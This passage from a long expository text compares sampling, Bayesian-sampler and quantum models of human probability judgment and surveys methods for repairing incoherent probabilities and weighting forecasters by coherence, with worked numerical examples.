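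Costello and Watts tested the first prediction on answers from 83 people about Irish weather. Each person judged 12 pairs of events, such as "cloudy" and "cold", rating each event alone and the two joined by "and" and by "or". On a scale from 0 to 100, the cancelling expression averaged 0.66 over 996 cases. The same people rated "A and B" as more likely than one of its parts in 49 percent of cases, so their individual answers were often incoherent. People who often made this error had averages about as close to zero as people who rarely made it.

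In a second experiment, 66 students judged nine pairs, this time including events such as "cold and not windy". Four expressions that should each leave d averaged 25.4, 22.5, 26.5 and 26.2. Two that should leave 2d averaged 48.7 and 52.7, close to twice the mean of the other four.

These results are less decisive than they look. In the second experiment, the cancelling expression averaged −3.9 and another cancelling expression averaged +3.8. Costello and Watts pooled the two to get the overall figure of −0.01 that they report. Each average comes from 594 cases and, if the cases are independent, is about three standard errors from zero. The "2d" results add no separate support, because each of those expressions is algebraically the sum of two of the "one d" expressions. A d of about 0.25 is also large, since it would mean that people misread one memory in four and gave an average probability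 of 25 percent to things they had never known to happen.

A simple mental shortcut can produce the cancellation, although Costello and Watts argue that none could, because the biases in four separate judgments would have to offset each other exactly. Håkan Nilsson and colleagues have proposed that people judge "A and B" by averaging the probabilities of A and B, with more weight on the lower one, and judge "A or B" the same way, with more weight on the higher one. If someone puts rain at 0.5 and wind at 0.4, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.43 for both and 0.47 for either. These add up to 0.90, the same as 0.5 plus 0.4. Someone using this rule would pass the first test without counting any memories. The test does show that people's errors have a regular structure, but identifying the cause requires other evidence.

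### Caution instead of error

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) explains the same regularities without any misreading. Its example is the coconut shy, a fairground game in which people throw balls to knock coconuts off sticks. It would be silly for someone who remembers or imagines only one throw, a successful one, to conclude that success is certain. A sensible person starts with some expectation about what probabilities are like and uses the sample to adjust it.

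The model represents this expectation by a number β, which works like β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures added to the count. With N real or imagined instances and an underlying probability p, the average estimate is

(Np + β)/(N + 2β).

If β is 1, the single successful throw gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. If a person draws eight instances and β is still 1, an event with an underlying probability of 0.05 gets an average estimate of (0.4 + 1)/10, or 0.14, and one with 0.90 gets (7.2 + 1)/10, or 0.82. These are the figures that the first model produced with d at 0.1. They agree because the two formulas are identical whenever

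d = β/(N + 2β),

which for N = 8 and β = 1 is one tenth. The Bayesian sampler therefore makes the same average predictions as the noise model for single events and for combinations with "and" and "or", including the sums that cancel and those that don't.

The distortion that comes from faulty recall in the first model is, in the second, a reasonable allowance for a small sample. This allowance makes the estimates less coherent but can make them more accurate. Suppose that underlying probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a person draws eight instances each time. Reporting the raw proportion gives an average squared error of 0.021, and adding the imaginary success and failure reduces it to 0.017. But the benefit depends on the person's expectation about the underlying probabilities being right. For an event with an underlying probability of 0.05, the same adjustment doubles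 the average squared error, from about 0.006 to 0.012, so a person who applies it to rare diseases will make less accurate estimates than one who reports the raw proportion.

"Accurate" here means close to the probability in the person's own memory or imagination. Neither model covers whether that probability matches the world.

The noise model and the Bayesian sampler differ in how they treat conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost if it is icy. In the noise model, a person counts the icy days and the days that are both icy and frosty, misreading some of each, then divides the second count by the first. In the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines only icy days and estimates the chance of frost as they would any other probability. Zhu and colleagues chose events for which this difference matters and asked 59 students about icy and frosty weather, and about "normal" and "typical"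 weather. Under the noise model, four identities involving conditional probabilities should average zero for both pairs. Seven of the eight averages differed from zero, in the directions the Bayesian sampler predicts. The Bayesian sampler also gave the best fit to the average answers of 40 of the 59 students, against 18 for the noise model.

A second experiment with 84 students used more loosely connected events, such as cold and rain. The identities were mostly consistent with zero, although the Bayesian sampler still fitted the averages of 52 students best. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the full spread of answers instead of the averages, the Bayesian sampler did better if they allowed a person to draw only a few instances, but the noise model did as well or better if they allowed many.

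### What repeated answers reveal

Even conditional probabilities may not distinguish the noise model from the Bayesian sampler, because a small change to the noise model lets it match the sampler there too. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, therefore looked at how much a person's answers to a repeated question vary.

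Consider an event that never occurs in a person's memory, and let d be 0.1 and N be 8. On the noise model, the person misreads a different number of memories each time, so the answers average 0.1 but vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. On the Bayesian sampler, the person finds no instances every time and makes the same adjustment, so the answer is always exactly 0.1. In general, if m is a person's average answer to a question, the variance of the answers should be

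- m(1 − m)/N on the noise model;
- m(1 − m)/N − d(1 − d)/N on the Bayesian sampler.

Both formulas describe an arch, with the most variation near one half, but the second arch is lower and reaches zero before the ends of the scale. To distinguish them, an investigator can plot variance against m(1 − m), fit a straight line and check whether its intercept is below zero, all without knowing anyone's underlying probabilities.

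Sundh and colleagues applied the method to four experiments in which participants answered each question three times. Three of the experiments were about English weather, and the fourth was about one-off events, such as an early general election. The line started below zero in all four.

| Experiment | Participants | Instances per judgment (N) | β | Equivalent d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: weather | 59 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
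| 2: weather | 84 | 6.7 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 3: weather | 69 | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 4: future events | 111 | 6.4 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The estimates suggest that people draw about three to seven instances before answering. A β below 1 means they expect most events to be very likely or very unlikely. Zhu and colleagues had found a similar β, 0.27, from how often English speakers use phrases such as "fair chance" and "doubtful" and the probabilities people assign to them.

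This is the best evidence for choosing between the models, and it favours the Bayesian sampler. It also counts against theories in which people follow a fixed rule and then add random error of constant size, because those predict a flat line instead of an arch. But misreading moves a person's answers along the arch without changing its shape, so the test can't rule out misreading, and Sundh and colleagues accept that both processes may occur. A model with constant noise on the log-odds scale can also produce the pattern for some settings. The evidence is clearer for groups than for individuals, since only 76 of the 323 participants individually showed a statistically significant result.

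The participants also answered all three times in one sitting. If they remembered their earlier answers, as Lindley, Tversky and Brown warned people would, the estimated variance will be too small and the estimated number of instances too large. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) later extended the approach to samples that depend on one another, and to choices, confidence and response times.

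### The quantum model

A third account replaces classical probability theory with another formal theory. The quantum probability model of Jerome Busemeyer, Emmanuel Pothos and colleagues uses the mathematics of quantum physics but doesn't assume that the brain is a quantum device. It represents a person's state of belief as an arrow of length 1 and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that direction. Some questions are "incompatible", meaning that a person must consider them one at a time, and answering the first changes the arrow before the person considers the second.

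For example, suppose Linda's description puts the arrow at 20 degrees from "feminist" and 80 degrees from "bank teller", and the two directions are 60 degrees apart. The probability that she is a feminist is then 0.88, and the probability that she is a bank teller is 0.03. Someone judging the combination thinks first of the feminist and then asks whether this feminist could be a bank teller, which gives 0.88 × 0.25, or 0.22, about seven times the probability of "bank teller" alone.

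The model makes a precise prediction about the sums discussed above. The chances that Linda is a feminist and a bank teller, 0.22, and a feminist but not a bank teller, 0.66, add up to exactly the 0.88 for "feminist". The event a person considers first therefore obeys the law, while the one considered second can break it. When one event causes the other, the model assumes people consider the cause first, so the sum for the cause should be zero. The noise model predicts a positive sum for both the cause and the effect.

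*Surprising rationality in probability judgment* (Costello, Watts and Fisher, 2018) reports four experiments on these differences. The sums for causes and for effects were both positive. People also rated combinations above the cause as often as above the effect, but the quantum model predicts they would do this only for the effect. It also made no difference whether the events were compatible. Two of the three researchers had devised the noise model, but the predictions were specific enough that either model could have failed.

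The quantum model still accounts well for the effects of question order. For example, the share of people who call Bill Clinton honest depends on whether they have just answered the same question about Al Gore. As Sundh and colleagues acknowledge, the Bayesian sampler doesn't explain this effect, because it assumes that people draw a fresh sample for every question. The noise model can explain it if earlier questions influence which memories come to mind. An order effect means that the first answer may have changed the belief the second question was supposed to measure.

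### Can noise explain the Linda problem?

In the original noise model, the average estimate for "A and B" can never exceed the average for A. The conjunction fallacy occurs in this model because individual estimates vary, so the estimate for "A and B" is sometimes higher than the estimate for A. This happens at most 50 percent of the time, when the two averages are equal, but the rate in the Linda problem was 85 percent.

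Costello and Watts first replied that such rates are inflated, because experiments that remove ambiguities in the question usually find rates between 10 and 50 percent. They also doubted that resemblance is the cause, because people make the error when betting on future events and when judging imaginary aliens about whom they have no stereotypes. People even make it when the two facts concern different people, such as Bob being a bank teller and Linda being a feminist.

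They later changed the model so that people misread combinations more often than single events, because there is more to check. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.05 for "bank teller" and 0.04 for "feminist bank teller", and that d is 0.10 for the first and 0.15 for the second. The average estimates are then 0.14 and 0.18, so most people would judge the combination more probable. The Bayesian sampler produces the same result if people draw fewer instances when they have to check two things. Both explanations work only when the combination is improbable. If its underlying probability is above one half, the extra distortion lowers the estimate, so both predict that no more than half of people will commit the fallacy.

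In *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, Crupi and Tentori (2016) raised two objections. First, they disputed the word "rational", because even if noise causes the conjunction fallacy, the resulting judgments are still systematically biased, and a person who bets on them will still lose. Second, experiments suggest that the fallacy depends on how strongly the evidence supports the added detail, which they call inductive confirmation. Linda's description greatly raises the probability that she is a feminist, whatever that probability was beforehand. In experiments by Tentori, Crupi and a colleague, high confirmation predicted the fallacy better than a large gap between the two separate probabilities, although that gap is a main factor in the noise model.

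Costello and Watts replied in the same year. As Costello and colleagues describe the dispute, both they and Busemeyer's group have pointed to experimental results that seem to contradict the confirmation account. These results weaken that account but don't by themselves support the noise model. The noise model can explain an error made by a majority only if it includes the added mistakes, and it doesn't obviously explain why support for the added detail would matter more than the probabilities do. Noise is a plausible source of many fallacies in everyday judgments about the weather, but it is a less convincing explanation of the Linda problem because the answers there followed resemblance so closely.

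### Distorted beliefs and noisy choices

The experiments described so far asked people for numbers. But investigators often see only people's choices, and a poor choice could come from a distorted belief or from carelessness in acting on a sound one. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) re-analysed older experiments to try to estimate the two separately.

In the largest, which Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether ran in California, students knew that a throw of a die would select one of two bingo cages. Two thirds of the balls in cage A carried the letter N, and half of those in cage B did. The students saw six balls drawn from the selected cage, with each ball going back before the next draw, and said which cage was more likely. Mu and colleagues assumed that a student forms a belief according to

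log-odds of A = β₀ + β₁ × (evidence from the balls) + β₂ × (prior log-odds),

where the evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely the sample is from A than from B. These β's are weights and have nothing to do with the β of the Bayesian sampler. A perfect Bayesian has β₀ = 0 and the other two equal to 1. The student then usually chooses the cage that seems more likely, but with a random error that matters most when the belief is near one half.

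For 221 students, the estimates were 0.05 for β₀, 2.38 for the weight on the balls and 1.86 for the weight on the prior. When cage A has a prior probability of one third and five of the six balls drawn carry an N, the correct probability of A is 0.58, but the estimated typical belief is 0.77. With random error added, the student chooses A about 81 percent of the time. Mu and colleagues firmly rejected the simpler idea that the students had correct beliefs and only chose noisily, so in this case at least, some of the error was systematic.

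This result depends on where the model puts the noise. A second version puts the random error in the calculation of the belief, fixes its size in advance and assumes that students always act on the belief they calculate. It gives weights of 1.05 and 0.97, which are indistinguishable from a Bayesian's. This version fits the choices less well, because students still made mistakes when the evidence was overwhelming, but the difference in weights between the two versions shows how much a recovered belief depends on the model's assumptions.

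Mu and colleagues also show that choices alone may reveal little about beliefs. One imaginary student has weights of 0.8 and some choice noise. Another has weights and noise a hundred times smaller, so his beliefs hardly move from one half. The two make almost identical choices unless the prior is close to 0 or 1. Other experiments in the re-analysis avoided this problem by paying subjects in a way that rewarded honest reports of their probabilities. But reported numbers are still pulled towards the middle, as both sampling models describe.

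### Working back to the underlying probability

An investigator who accepts either sampling model can reverse the pull. If m is a person's average answer to a question, the underlying probability is

(m − d)/(1 − 2d).

The result is very sensitive to d near the ends of the scale, where accuracy often matters most.

| Assumed d | Underlying probability if the average answer is 0.14 | If the average answer is 0.82 |
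|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The published estimates of d range from about 0.04, in the variance data, to about 0.25, in the students' judgments of Irish weather. At 0.25, an average answer of 0.14 would be impossible, because it would imply a negative probability. A known explanation for part of this gap is that people may make more mistakes with combinations of events than with single events, which would make the sums that should equal d come out larger. If d were 0.10 for single events and 0.15 for combinations, P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) would average 0.15 for an event A with an underlying probability of 0.5. An investigator who used that figure as d would overcorrect answers about single events.

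The average is also hard to obtain. If each answer rests on eight instances, answers averaging 0.14 have a standard deviation of about 0.12 under the noise model. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes nearly 40 independent answers, and nobody can answer the same question that many times without remembering some earlier answers. Averaging over many people is easier, but it gives the group's average opinion rather than what any one member believes.

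When there is only one answer, it may be better not to correct it. Suppose a person draws eight instances, all successes, and with β at 1 says 0.9. The formula turns this into 1, restoring the overconfidence that the person's caution had removed. Correcting makes sense when there are many answers because together they contain many more instances than any one of them, so the caution is no longer needed.

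The calculation depends on three further assumptions. The person must have a stable underlying probability that doesn't change with the wording of the question. The distortion must be symmetrical around one half and about equal for all single events. And the instances must come to mind in proportion to what the person believes. The gastroenteritis judgments and the order effects both cast doubt on the first assumption. All three are reasonable for repeatable events like the weather, where people have plenty of memories and little at stake, but much less so for a lawsuit or an election.

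Where the two sampling models hold, the investigator recovers the underlying belief that Lindley, Tversky and Brown call π. The models describe how statements stray from beliefs, which Lindley, Tversky and Brown left the investigator to supply. But when the belief itself is biased, the correction can make a forecast worse. If a plaintiff's estimates of the chance of a large award average 0.7 and d is 0.1, the correction raises his forecast to 0.75, further from what a neutral stranger would expect.

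## Which coherent probabilities should replace incoherent ones?

A person who finds a contradiction in his probabilities can usually remove it in several ways, and the laws of probability don't determine which to choose. Savage complained about this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He observed that people give up the opinions they are unsure of to keep the ones they are sure of, but he knew of no way to make "sure" and "unsure" precise. Lindley and colleagues quote this complaint and answer it with their surveying model. In that model, being sure of a number means expecting only a small error in it.

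### Two estimates of one number

In their simplest case, a man estimates a 0.40 probability that he will get cancer in his lifetime, a 0.70 probability that he will die of it if he gets it, and a 0.35 probability that he will die of it. The first two figures imply that his probability of dying of cancer is 0.40 × 0.70, or 0.28, so he has estimated the same probability twice, directly as 0.35 and indirectly as 0.28.

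Suppose that each stated number contains an independent error with the same variance. An error in the 0.40 changes the product by only 0.70 times as much, and an error in the 0.70 changes it by 0.40 times as much. The variance of the indirect estimate is then about 0.70² + 0.40², or 0.65, times the variance of the direct one. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives

(0.35 + 0.28/0.65) / (1 + 1/0.65) = 0.31.

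The indirect estimate gets the larger weight even though it rests on two fallible judgments, because multiplying by numbers below 1 shrinks their errors. This calculation is a shortcut for least squares, which finds the coherent figures with the smallest sum of squared differences from the stated ones. The full method also adjusts the other two figures, to about 0.43 and 0.72, whose product is 0.31.

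The answer changes if the man trusts some of his judgments more than others.

| How far he trusts each judgment | Probability of dying of cancer |
|---|---|
| All three equally | 0.31 |
| The direct estimate twice as much (half the variance) | 0.32 |
| The other two twice as much | 0.30 |
| The direct estimate completely | 0.35 |
| The other two completely | 0.28 |

Every row is coherent, so choosing between them requires information about the errors. Lindley and colleagues got this information from another man, whose probabilities for five causes of his own death added up to only 0.83. They asked him for a range around each probability and treated its width as a measure of standard deviation, so the probabilities with wide ranges changed most in the correction. This gives Savage's "sure" and "unsure" a numerical meaning, but the ranges are also judgments by the same fallible person. If he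 is very sure of a bad estimate, the correction will keep it and make his better estimates worse to fit it.

The corrected probabilities also depend on the scale used to measure the errors. If the errors are equally large on the probability scale, each of the man's five figures rises by 0.034. If they are equally large in log-odds, his probability of cancer rises by 0.06 and his probability of an unnatural death by only 0.01.

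Reconciling several estimates can also make a person too confident in the result. In another of their examples, someone gives a probability of 0.7 to an energy crisis in the next decade. He also gives it 0.5 if a good method of using solar energy appears and 0.8 if none does, two cases he considers equally likely. These last judgments imply a probability of 0.65, and reconciling that with his direct estimate gives 0.67. If the errors in his judgments are independent, the reconciled value has three times the precision (the inverse of the variance) of a single judgment. But a person who overrates the danger of an oil embargo will probably do so in all his estimates. If the errors have correlations of 0.5, the reconciled value is still 0.67, but its precision is only 1.5 times that of a single judgment.

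### The nearest coherent distribution

Least squares can be extended to any number of judgments. The first step is to list every possible state of the world, such as warm and wet, warm and dry, cold and wet, and cold and dry. Any probabilities for these states that add up to 1 determine a coherent probability for "rain", "rain or cold" and every other event. A computer then searches for the state probabilities that bring these event probabilities nearest to the stated ones. Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001), in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, used a method of this kind on students' judgments about the weather. Thirty yes-or-no events can combine in more than a billion ways, so large problems need approximations.

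Which coherent probabilities are nearest to a set of incoherent ones depends on how distance is measured. Suppose an engineer knows that exactly one of three parts has caused a fault, and assigns probabilities of 0.80 to the pump, 0.35 to the valve and 0.05 to the sensor. These sum to 1.20, and three common methods of adjusting them to sum to 1 give three different results.

| Repair | Pump | Valve | Sensor |
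|---|---|---|---|
| None (stated figures) | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Smallest squared distance | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0 |
| Smallest relative entropy | 0.715 | 0.253 | 0.032 |
| Simple rescaling | 0.667 | 0.292 | 0.042 |

Squared distance takes the same amount from each figure until one of them reaches zero. Relative entropy measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it treats each figure q as a yes-or-no judgment, and the repair picks new figures p with the smallest total of

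p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

This multiplies the odds of every part by the same number, about 0.63. Rescaling instead divides each probability by 1.20. Minimizing relative entropy gives the same result as rescaling if one leaves out the second term and compares only the probabilities of the three parts.

The engineer thought the sensor unlikely, but minimizing squared distance gives it a probability of 0, which Bayes' theorem can never raise, whatever a later test shows. Relative entropy and rescaling both keep the sensor as a possibility but differ in how much they lower the pump's probability.

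Even relative entropy can produce an unwanted zero. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.20 to Linda being a bank teller and 0.30 to her being a feminist bank teller. The least-squares repair sets both at 0.25, and relative entropy also makes them equal, so both methods give zero probability to Linda being a bank teller but not a feminist. This happens because each method picks the coherent probabilities closest to the original ones by its own measure, and here those lie on the edge of what coherence allows.

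The fuller Bayesian method avoids this by averaging over all the coherent beliefs the person might have instead of picking the nearest one. If every coherent pair of beliefs is equally likely beforehand and each stated figure has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the averages are about 0.27 for "bank teller" and 0.23 for "feminist bank teller". These averages are a more sensible opinion about Linda, but they depend on an extra assumption about what people are likely to believe.

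### Ranges and linear programming

Conditional probabilities make least squares harder to use because the multiplication rule makes the set of coherent answers curved, so a computer may find a repair that is better only than similar ones. Nau proposed linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution when all the conditions are linear equations or inequalities. His program finds probabilities for the possible states that minimise the largest gap between a stated figure and its replacement. For a conditional judgment, such as a probability of 0.8 for rain on day two if day one is wet, the gap is the difference between P(both days wet) and 0.8 × P(day one wet). This keeps the problem linear, but the gap is no longer exactly the error in the conditional probability.

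Nau tried the method on seven judgments that one of the 1978 paper's three authors had made about how another would die. He had given 0.33 to heart failure, 0.27 to cancer, 0.23 to other diseases and 0.12 to an unnatural death, a total of 0.95. He had also given probabilities for the three natural causes assuming the death would be natural, and these were inconsistent with the first four. The program raised heart failure to 0.343, cancer to 0.282, other diseases to 0.243 and unnatural death to 0.133. It also lowered the conditional probability of heart failure from 0.41 to 0.395, the value implied by the new figures.

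The same calculation finds the best bet against the person. If a bettor may place only a limited number of bets, the most he can be sure of winning equals the largest gap that remains after the best repair. Nau also interprets this gap as the smallest cut the person could take of every bet to prevent a sure loss.

Linear programming can also handle people who give a range instead of a single number. Suppose a forecaster would pay up to $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and would sell one for $70 or more. For a ticket that pays $100 if it stays dry, his prices are $35 and $60. His rain prices imply that the chance of rain is between 0.50 and 0.70, and his dry-day prices imply that it is between 0.40 and 0.65. Together, they narrow the range to between 0.50 and 0.65. If the ranges do not overlap, the program finds the smallest widening that makes them compatible.

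Nau thought the best remedy for incoherence was for the person to reconsider their answers. He recommended using the program to explore the coherent options near the original ones, and warned against accepting its first solution as final. This advice is sensible because the program's solution depends on weights that are as uncertain as the variances in the cancer example.

### Degrees of incoherence

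A person may want to know how serious a contradiction is before deciding whether to repair it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, measured this by how much a bettor can be sure of winning from the person, relative to the size of the bets. Suppose someone gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to a dry day. A bettor sells him a ticket that pays $1 on each for 60 cents, so he pays $1.20, collects $1 whatever the weather, and loses 20 cents. The loss is divided by the size of the bets because doubling them would double the loss without making him any less coherent. Schervish and colleagues consider several ways of measuring that size.

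| Measure of the size of the bets | Size | Rate of incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Face value of both tickets | $2.00 | 0.10 |
| Face value of the largest ticket | $1.00 | 0.20 |
| The most he could lose on each ticket, added together | $1.20 | 0.17 |
| The most the bettor could lose on each ticket, added together | $0.80 | 0.25 |

Whether a person's sure loss is measured against the face value of the tickets or against his own possible loss can change which of two people counts as more incoherent. Someone who would pay one cent for a $1 ticket on a logical contradiction has a rate of 0.01 by face value, far below the 0.10 of the man with two 0.6s. But he is certain to lose everything he stakes, so measured against his own possible loss his rate is 1, the same as if he had paid 90 cents. By that second measure, a mathematician with a little doubt about a proven theorem would count as just as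 incoherent as someone who rejected it, so face value seems the better measure for ordinary purposes.

Schervish and colleagues also applied the measure to professional statisticians. Many of them reject a hypothesis whenever the data would have had less than a 5 percent chance of arising if it were true, however precise their instruments. In the paper's example, this habit implies a prior probability for the hypothesis of 0.76 when the measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and 0.67 when they have a standard deviation of 2. An instrument's precision is not evidence about the hypothesis, so the two priors conflict, and a bettor could exploit this at a rate of 0.08.

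Like the Dutch book itself, none of these rates identifies the judgment at fault.

### The accuracy argument

De Finetti also gave an argument for coherence that doesn't involve betting. Suppose a forecaster's penalty for each probability is its squared distance from 1 if the event happens and from 0 if it does not. If he gives 0.9 to rain and 0.5 to a dry day, his total penalty is 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26 if it rains and 0.9² + 0.5² = 1.06 if it stays dry. Probabilities of 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for a dry day would lower his penalty in both cases, to 0.18 if it rains and 0.98 if it stays dry.

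The reason is visible in a diagram with the probability of rain on one axis and the probability of a dry day on the other. A wet day is the point (1, 0) and a dry day is (0, 1). The coherent forecasts are the points on the straight line between them, because every coherent forecast is a weighted average of the possible outcomes. The forecaster's point, (0.9, 0.5), lies off the line, and moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both ends. The same geometry works for any number of events, so for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every possible world.

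The argument depends on how one measures inaccuracy. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and the penalty for each probability is its distance from the truth instead of the square of that distance. Someone who gives each candidate one third gets a penalty of 2/3 for the winner and 1/3 for each loser, or 4/3 in all. Someone who gives each candidate 0 gets a penalty of only 1. The second forecast is incoherent because one candidate must win, but it has the lower penalty whoever wins.

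Statisticians have reason to reject this measure, because people can lower their expected penalty by misstating their beliefs. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 gets the lowest expected penalty by saying 1. A penalty is a proper scoring rule if people always minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. The squared penalty is proper, and so is the logarithmic penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that the result holds for every continuous rule that adds up penalties event by event and makes honesty the single best policy. For each incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every possible world, and no coherent set can be improved on in this way.

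The philosopher James Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), used results of this kind to argue that incoherence is a fault in the beliefs themselves, whether or not anyone bets on them. He had argued this in 1998, but by 2009 he thought some of his original conditions on accuracy measures were poorly justified and stronger than the argument needed. His central principle is that a set of credences is irrational if another set is at least as accurate in every possible world and more accurate in some. Joyce treats this principle as a constraint on the choice of measure. If credences that seem perfectly reasonable turn out to be irrational under a measure, he thinks the measure does not capture what makes beliefs good.

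### Why accuracy does not pick the repair

A probability of 0.70 is only one of many coherent forecasts that beat the forecaster's original pair. Under the squared penalty, any probability of rain from 0.64 to 0.72 does better whether or not it rains. Under the logarithmic penalty, the range is 0.68 to 0.77. Rescaling his figures would give 0.64, which is a sure improvement only under the squared penalty, and minimising relative entropy would give 0.75, which is a sure improvement only under the logarithmic one. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, has studied repairs that match the measure of distance to the measure of accuracy, so that moving to the nearest coherent set always improves accuracy, but someone still has to choose the measure of accuracy.

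A more serious problem is that the best repair may lie outside both ranges. Suppose the forecaster got his 0.9 from a long record in which it rained on nine out of ten such days, and gave 0.5 to a dry day without thinking. He should then keep the 0.9 and lower the 0.5 to 0.1. The new pair does not beat his original one in every possible world, because its penalty is 1.62 if the day stays dry. Judged by the record, though, its expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18, while the expected penalty for 0.70 and 0.30 is 0.26. In 2012, Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson similarly objected to Joyce that every set of credences that beats a person's own may conflict with that person's evidence.

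Joyce's conclusion can survive this objection if it is only a criticism of incoherent beliefs. He says that criticising someone's credences does not imply that they should take any particular action. A forecaster can accept that something is wrong with his pair of probabilities and still check the rainfall records to find out which one to change.

The philosopher Julia Staffel, partly in work with Glauber De Bona, has asked what people gain if they can become only somewhat more coherent. If the forecaster moves halfway towards 0.70 and 0.30, to 0.80 and 0.40, his penalty falls by 0.06 whether it rains or stays dry. But if he instead keeps 0.90 for rain and lowers the dry day from 0.50 to 0.30, his total also falls from 1.40 to 1.20, yet his penalty in dry weather rises from 1.06 to 1.30. Reducing incoherence is guaranteed to improve accuracy only when the probabilities move in certain directions,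 and a person with good evidence may have reason to move them in another.

### Does repair improve real forecasts?

In the weather study by Osherson and colleagues, college students estimated the chances of simple and complex events, and no student's estimates were coherent. The computer found coherent estimates close to each student's, and these were reliably more accurate than the originals under the squared penalty.

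Part of this improvement may be mathematically guaranteed. If a repair minimises squared distance over a set of unconditional judgments, the squared penalty for the whole set must fall by at least the squared distance the figures moved. This would happen even for a student who knew nothing about the weather. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than the fact that there is one, and the guaranteed part is small when the coherent figures are close to the original ones.

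Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7, and a forecaster's answers about rain and about a dry day each contain an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. His expected penalty on the rain question is 0.220, of which 0.210 comes from the unpredictability of the weather. Reconciling the two answers halves the variance of his error and lowers the penalty to 0.215. Averaging ten such forecasters without reconciling their answers lowers it further, to 0.211. Reconciling can remove only the errors that make answers conflict, so it does not help if all ten forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain and understate the chance of a dry day by the same amount.

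The mathematical guarantee also applies only to the total penalty across all the judgments, but a decision may depend on just one of them. Suppose Ben assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.8 to a dry day. The least-squares repair changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. If it rains, his total penalty falls from 0.80 to 0.72, but his penalty on the rain question rises from 0.16 to 0.36.

### Repairing judgments and weighting people

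With a group of forecasters, an investigator can give less weight to the people whose own answers conflict most with each other, as well as correcting each person's answers. Studies often combine the two steps, and their effects are easy to confuse. Suppose Ann, who gives 0.8 to rain and 0.2 to a dry day, joins Ben. The group's forecast of rain depends on how the investigator corrects incoherent answers and how much weight each person gets.

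| | Equal weights | Three times as much weight on Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Repaired answers | 0.60 | 0.70 |

If it rains, the extra weight on Ann has made the average more accurate and the repair has made it less accurate. The plain average and the repaired, weighted average are both 0.70, so someone who compared only those two might conclude that neither step made any difference.

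The result can also depend on whether the answers are repaired before or after averaging, a question Pettigrew has examined in detail. With least squares and equal weights, Ann's and Ben's answers give 0.60 for rain in either order. With rescaling, repairing first gives 0.61 and averaging first gives 0.58.

Another difficulty is that many experts in real groups skip questions. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* points out that plain averaging works properly only if every expert is coherent and answers every question. Finding the coherent distribution nearest to all the answers together requires neither condition, since a skipped question adds nothing to the distance.

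The largest test used forecasts of the 2008 American presidential election. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* drew on nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people. It compared repair that weighted everyone equally with repair that gave more weight to people who seemed more credible, and the weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate. Both methods included repair, so the extra gain came from the weighting. The study by Osherson and colleagues measures the effect of repair itself, because it compares each student's original answers with the same student's repaired ones.

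*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) extended coherence weighting to cases where an investigator mainly wants the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each forecaster also judges several related events, and conflicts among those answers help set the forecaster's weight. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* also varied how the questions were asked, using both direct estimates and relative judgments, such as how many times more likely one event is than another.

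In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues treat weighting by coherence as a separate technique from repair, and cite earlier research in which weighting improved accuracy. It could do so in two ways. In some tasks, such as combining a base rate with a test result, the correct answer follows from the laws of probability, so obeying those laws is part of getting the answer right. In other tasks, such as general knowledge questions, coherence can only be a sign that the person knows the subject. Sampling models of judgment suggest why it might be a good sign, since someone who draws on thirty remembered instances will give steadier answers than someone who draws on three, and those answers will usually be closer to the truth.

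Evidence from intelligence work fits this pattern only loosely. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami compared analysts trained in a standard method for weighing rival hypotheses with untrained colleagues. The untrained analysts were slightly more accurate and slightly more coherent. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, also do at least as well as others on tests of coherence.

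Coherence can be a misleading sign of knowledge. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass the simplest test of coherence by giving 0.5 to every event and 0.5 to its opposite, and would get more weight than a well-informed forecaster whose answers add up to 1.05. Someone who sees an event and its opposite one after the other can also subtract the first answer from 1 to get the second. Weighting coherent forecasters heavily makes such mistakes more harmful, because the group's forecast then depends on only a few people. An investigator can reduce the risk by spacing related questions apart and by including combinations of events. For example, someone who gives 0.5 to rain, to rain with wind and to rain without wind is incoherent, because the last two probabilities should add up to the first.

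## Can a belief be coherent and still be a bias?

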